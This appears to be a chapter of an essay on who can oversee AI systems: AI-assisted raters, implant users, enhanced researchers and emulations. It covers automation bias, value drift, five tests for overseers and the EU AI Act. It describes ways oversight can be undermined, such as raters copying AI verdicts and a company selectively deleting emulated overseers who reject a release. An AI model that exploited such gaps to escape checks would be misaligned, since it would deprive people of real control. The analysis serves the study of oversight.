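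For oversight, Otto's automatic endorsement of what he reads in his notebook matters more than which side of this dispute is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas people should check a language model because models are often confident when they are wrong. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". A careless user comes closer to Otto's automatic endorsement. The AI's verdict becomes part of her mind only to the extent that she stops checking it, and to that extent she is no longer a separate check on the AI.

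A rater's sincerity wouldn't make her judgment correct. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake as the museum's address, and who now sincerely believes that the museum is there. A rater whose assistant had misjudged some code could believe just as sincerely that it was safe.

Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from earlier work that doesn't require users to endorse a tool's output automatically. The term comes with a warning that people may lose the abilities they extend, become dependent, or be manipulated through the extender. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, suggest instead that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for the meanings it produces. This condition is more useful for oversight, because someone who takes responsibility for a verdict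 has a reason to check it.

### Who wrote the words

Responsibility is a practical problem for people like the man with ALS, whose implant turns his attempts to speak into text. Such a decoder combines evidence from the person's neurons with a language model's expectations. In simplified form:

P(word | signal) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word)

P(signal | word) is how likely the recorded brain activity would be if he were attempting that word. P(word) is the probability the language model assigns to the word, given what came before. ∝ means "is proportional to".

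*Illustration 20: a decoder displays the wrong verdict.* A man with an implant oversees an AI system and tries to say "reject". His brain activity is four times as likely if he is attempting "reject" as if he is attempting "approve". But nearly all his earlier verdicts were approvals, so the decoder's language model assigns "approve" ten times the probability of "reject". Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 4 in favour of "approve", or a probability of 71 per cent, so the decoder displays "approve" on the screen.

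He can still make the verdict his own by reading and correcting it, just as an executive takes responsibility for a letter her secretary drafted. But he has to check every word that matters, because one wrong word can reverse a verdict, even in a sentence that may be accurate enough for conversation.

A better language model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to notice because they would be things he might well have said. He could avoid the problem by giving his verdicts with a cursor and using the speech decoder only to explain them, provided the language model had no influence on where he clicked.

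### Advice from a better-informed self

If an enhancement improved the overseer's own brain, she might no longer speak for other people, or even for the person she used to be, though her words would undoubtedly still be hers.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. *Ideal-advisor theories* hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of her would want for her. Railton (1986) gives an influential version in *Moral Realism*. Metapsychology's review of his essay collection, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes the central thought experiment, in which a person, A, gains complete information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The resulting person, A+, is then asked what he would want A to want. In one of Railton's examples, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse. His better-informed self would want him to want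 clear fluids instead.

A+ is choosing for A. Knowing everything, he might find every novel predictable, but he could still want A to enjoy novels. An enhanced overseer would likewise have to distinguish what she now enjoys from what would be good for people unlike her.

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives cases in which such advice seems right. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that donating the money to fight malaria would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand. He can't bear to do it, but if he could reflect calmly, he would want himself to. In both cases, the better judge is still very close to the original person.

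The judgment of a person's fully informed self might not still be that person's judgment. Norlin (1995) reviews two arguments by the philosopher Connie Rosati about such a self acting as the person's advisor. The first is that the advisor may care about things the person doesn't. To understand how a man's blunt remarks hurt his friends, his advisor needs empathy. If the man has none, the advisor's wishes may move him no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it. The second argument is that such an advisor may be impossible. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality was left to prefer either.

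Norlin replies that both arguments work only against *full* information. They might not apply to an advisor who knew everything the person herself could know. This favours modest enhancement, which would leave the overseer able to appreciate much the same things as before.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also calls the approach "unworkable". An advisor comparing two lives seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. If she lives one after the other and remembers the first, the second won't be the same for her as for someone who had lived no other life. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge them differently at different times, with no way to tell which judgment is right. Gwern Branwen's *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs the argument, objects that the argument requires an advisor who never makes mistakes. People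 compare lives imperfectly all the time, and an advisor who did so somewhat better would still be useful.

This is a good reply if the aim is to find a better overseer rather than to define what is good. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are weak against a modestly enhanced overseer who offers advice, but much stronger against one who claims the final say on the grounds that she understands everything.

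It is also unclear what would make her judgment about values more accurate. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, the philosopher David Enoch notes that people keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if what is good for people depends entirely on what they want, we need an explanation of why improved wants would be closer to the truth. Enhancement doesn't raise this problem when the task is to catch errors such as bugs, because they exist regardless of what anyone thinks.

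### What everyone would want

Yudkowsky proposed a collective version of the ideal advisor in 2004. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI would work out what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes converged. Nobody would have to be enhanced, because the AI would only calculate what enhanced people would want. An enhanced researcher would be a real example of such a person, but only one, produced by one kind of enhancement.

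Yudkowsky classified such conclusions by their *distance* from people as they are now. People would agree with a short-distance conclusion once someone had explained it. They would need a long education and a lot of argument before they agreed with a medium-distance one, and they would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. The same scale applies to an enhanced overseer's conclusions. The people she represents can check the short-distance ones themselves but would have to take her word for the long-distance ones.

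Greater understanding may not make people's wishes converge. Railton discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who can recognise that his attitude is unjust and still ask why that should matter to him. Greater intelligence might help the knave identify injustice without making him care more about it. Carlsmith adds that even one person may have no single idealised self. Her final values might depend on the order in which she heard arguments or modified her mind, and each resulting self might approve of the path that produced it. She would then have to decide which self to trust, and asking an idealised self to decide would raise the same question.

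In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates the problem by imagining a world in which people serve ants. A council tries to determine what the ants would want if they could understand what people understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The ants can't confirm this, because they would have to be different creatures to understand the question. Conitzer argues that if the council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would still be following its own conclusions about what is good for ants.

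Conitzer states the fixed-human assumption openly, as a condition he calls "no cyborgs and no biohacking". Without it, the council could enhance an ant and ask her. She would understand the question, but it would be hard to tell whether she wanted to travel because she was an ant or because she had been enhanced.

An AI might also predict what a panel of people would decide and act on the prediction without convening the panel. If the prediction was accurate, the panel would only have confirmed it. But somebody would first have to compare such predictions with real panels' decisions, and keep doing so because people's values change.

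### Value drift

*Value drift* here means a change in what someone cares about that is caused by enhancement. It isn't always bad, and Denny might welcome coming to care more about distant strangers. But an overseer whose values drift could still catch errors as well as before while settling questions in ways that fewer and fewer people would accept.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post about enhancing people with brain–computer interfaces, describes a patient who could press a button to stimulate an electrode deep in her brain, which gave her erotic pleasure. She pressed it so often that she neglected all her obligations. Such an extreme change in an overseer would at least be obvious, and it would make her less capable. According to the post, it would be more worrying if someone kept her abilities but lost some of her empathy for people outside her own group.

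The post argues that people can resist value drift because they can observe their own motives, and that enhancement would make them better at it. By comparison, developers know little about what happens inside an AI. This is a conjecture, and the post concedes that it is not yet clear which kind of implant would greatly increase ability while preserving introspection. Introspection may also fail when it is most needed, because a person must use her altered mind to check whether her values have changed.

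Outsiders can provide some protection. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It site, expect the problem of trusting enhanced people to be manageable if they start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in an institution with well-designed incentives. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* would also look for people who had kept promises that went against their own interests when they expected no reward.

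The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate enhancement from *radical enhancement*, which raises abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he warns against judging a radical change by how people feel about it afterwards. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with contented copies, but the copies' contentment gives the remaining people no reason to join them. Similarly, if an enhanced overseer said she was glad to have changed, that would be weak evidence that the change was good.

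Asking her before the change avoids this difficulty, but a series of small changes can still add up to one she would never have agreed to.

*Illustration 21: approving every step.* The programmer has ten enhancements, each of which reduces the current weight she gives to other people's privacy by 10 per cent. She approves each one beforehand because she accepts any change of less than 15 per cent. After all ten, she gives privacy only 35 per cent of its original weight. If she had compared each new version with her original self, she would have stopped after the first, because the second would have brought the total loss to 19 per cent.

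Another suggestion in the comments on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is to keep an earlier version of the person and let it examine later versions and undo changes. This would be possible for an emulation. A biological person could instead write down beforehand how she would decide some hard cases, and ask unenhanced colleagues to compare her later decisions with those answers. Either safeguard might block improvements that the earlier version couldn't appreciate.

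### Five tests for an augmented overseer

The arguments so far suggest five tests:

1. *Independence.* Does she catch the errors of the system she oversees, or does she tend to make the same ones?
2. *Unaided explanation.* Can she explain her verdict with every AI system switched off, as she would have to in a comprehension audit?
3. *Continuity of values.* Does she settle questions about what people want as she would have before, or at least for reasons that her earlier self would recognise?
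4. *Endorsement by the earlier self.* Did she understand the change and agree to it beforehand?
5. *Acceptance by the people represented.* If they knew how she had changed, would they still let her decide for them, and could they remove her?

The independence test concerns catching errors, and the last three tests concern standing. Unaided explanation helps with both, because it shows whether the overseer understands the work and gives other people something to dispute. The table applies the tests to four overseers.

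| Overseer | Independence | Unaided explanation | Continuity of values | Endorsement by the earlier self | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who sees AI verdicts | Often fails | Fails if she copied the verdict | Probably passes at first | Passes if she knew the AI might sway her | Likely, unless people learn how often she copies |
| Implant user whose words a language model completes | Passes if he controls the verdict | Passes if he may use the implant to speak | Probably passes | Passes if he chose the implant | Likely |
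| Genetically enhanced researcher | Passes | Passes, though others may not follow | No earlier self to compare | No earlier self to ask | Uncertain |
| Emulation | Passes if its operator can't choose the verdict | Passes | Passes at first if the copy is accurate | Passes if the original agreed | Doubtful |

**The rater** has the most ordinary mind of the four and the least independence. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, assistance made people worse at correcting the AI's errors, although the people themselves had not been enhanced. The public might accept the rater's decisions just because a person made them, without knowing how little she contributed.

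The implant user shows why "unaided" needs a careful definition. He can hardly make himself understood without his implant, so he would fail a literal version of the test for reasons unrelated to his judgment. A fair test would remove help with judging but keep help with communicating. The two can be hard to separate, because a language model that completes his sentences may also supply part of his argument.

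**The genetically enhanced researcher** never had an unenhanced self, because her parents agreed to the enhancement before she existed. She therefore can't compare her values with the ones she would otherwise have had, but comparing them with her unenhanced siblings' values could be a rough substitute. If she disagreed with her siblings about what people want much more than they disagreed with one another, the enhancement might have affected her values. One such family would prove little, because siblings differ for many reasons, but a consistent pattern across many families would be better evidence.

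The emulation would be the easiest to test for continuity. Researchers could ask the original person and the copy the same thousand questions, and they could restart an early copy for later comparisons. But at 100 times normal speed, the copy would live through a century in one year, and its values might change a great deal.

An emulation would also depend on whoever owned the computer it ran on. If the company that built the AI also ran the emulated overseer, it could pause her, edit her or keep only the copies it liked.

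Suppose a company has copies of an emulated programmer examine an AI system it wants to release. The copies see the evidence in slightly different orders, which leads 90 per cent of them to reject the system and 10 per cent to approve it. If the company runs 50 copies separately, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. The company could then delete the copies that rejected the system and report that its overseer had approved the release.

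The process in this illustration would be worthless as oversight even if every copy were independent of the AI, able to explain her verdict and faithful to the original's values. The tests therefore have to cover how an organisation selects its overseers as well as the overseers themselves.

### Where the tests conflict

The more an overseer's ability exceeds other people's, the harder it is for them to follow her explanations. Her track record can partly make up for this when she is catching errors. If she has reported a hundred bugs that nobody else understood at first, and later failures confirmed ninety-five of them, people have good reason to listen to her next report. Decisions about what people want don't produce such a record, because no later failure shows whether she weighed privacy against safety correctly.

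Being able to explain a verdict also doesn't make it right. An enhanced overseer may be exceptionally persuasive, and their explanation could convince people to accept a bad decision.

A strict test of continuity of values can reject a change that the earlier self endorsed. Denny might ask for a more vivid imagination because he wants to become someone who would rather donate than buy a piano. If the change worked, he would fail the test. The test therefore has to allow changes made for reasons the earlier self would recognise, but this makes drift harder to detect, since a clever person can find a respectable reason for almost any change.

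Public acceptance can conflict with all the other tests. People might reject a careful enhanced researcher because they resented her advantages, and prefer a rater who copied an AI they already liked. Their preference shouldn't decide who checks for errors, because a bug harms them whether or not they like the person who found it. Their preference counts for much more when the task is to settle what they want, because an overseer who passes every other test still has no obvious right to decide for people who have refused her.

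The two jobs could therefore go to different people. An enhanced programmer could work out that a strict deadline would save money but wrongly cut off 400 claimants a year. A panel of ordinary people, including some claimants, could then decide whether to have the deadline. The programmer would still have some influence, because she would choose which consequences to describe and how. Another overseer, preferably one with a different kind of augmentation, could check her description.

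This division works only while the panel can understand its options. In one of Conitzer's scenarios, people may help the ants only in ways that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die. An overseer restricted to options that ordinary people understood might have to give up similarly large benefits. If she went beyond those options, she would be deciding for people who couldn't tell whether they agreed with her. Enhancing the panel too would help its members understand, but also make them less like everyone else.

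### What the law and AI companies require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

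A natural person is a human being, not a company or other legal entity. A rater, an implant user and a genetically enhanced researcher would all qualify. An emulation probably would not, even if it passed more of the five tests than the rater. Article 14 comes closest to the independence test in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. They check the match independently of each other, but both might still defer to the system.

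People who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) object that laws such as the AI Act call for effective oversight without defining it as an ability people have to develop. They argue that schools and professional training should teach this ability, including the habit of pausing to question one's own motives.

AI companies use "human oversight" mainly to describe authority over their models. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because a model may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, the models serve people subject to human oversight and limits that OpenAI sets. In this sense, an overseer has the same authority whether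 she judges alone, uses an implant or copies an AI's verdict. A model could defer to her as its developers intended even if her decision had come from another copy of the same model.
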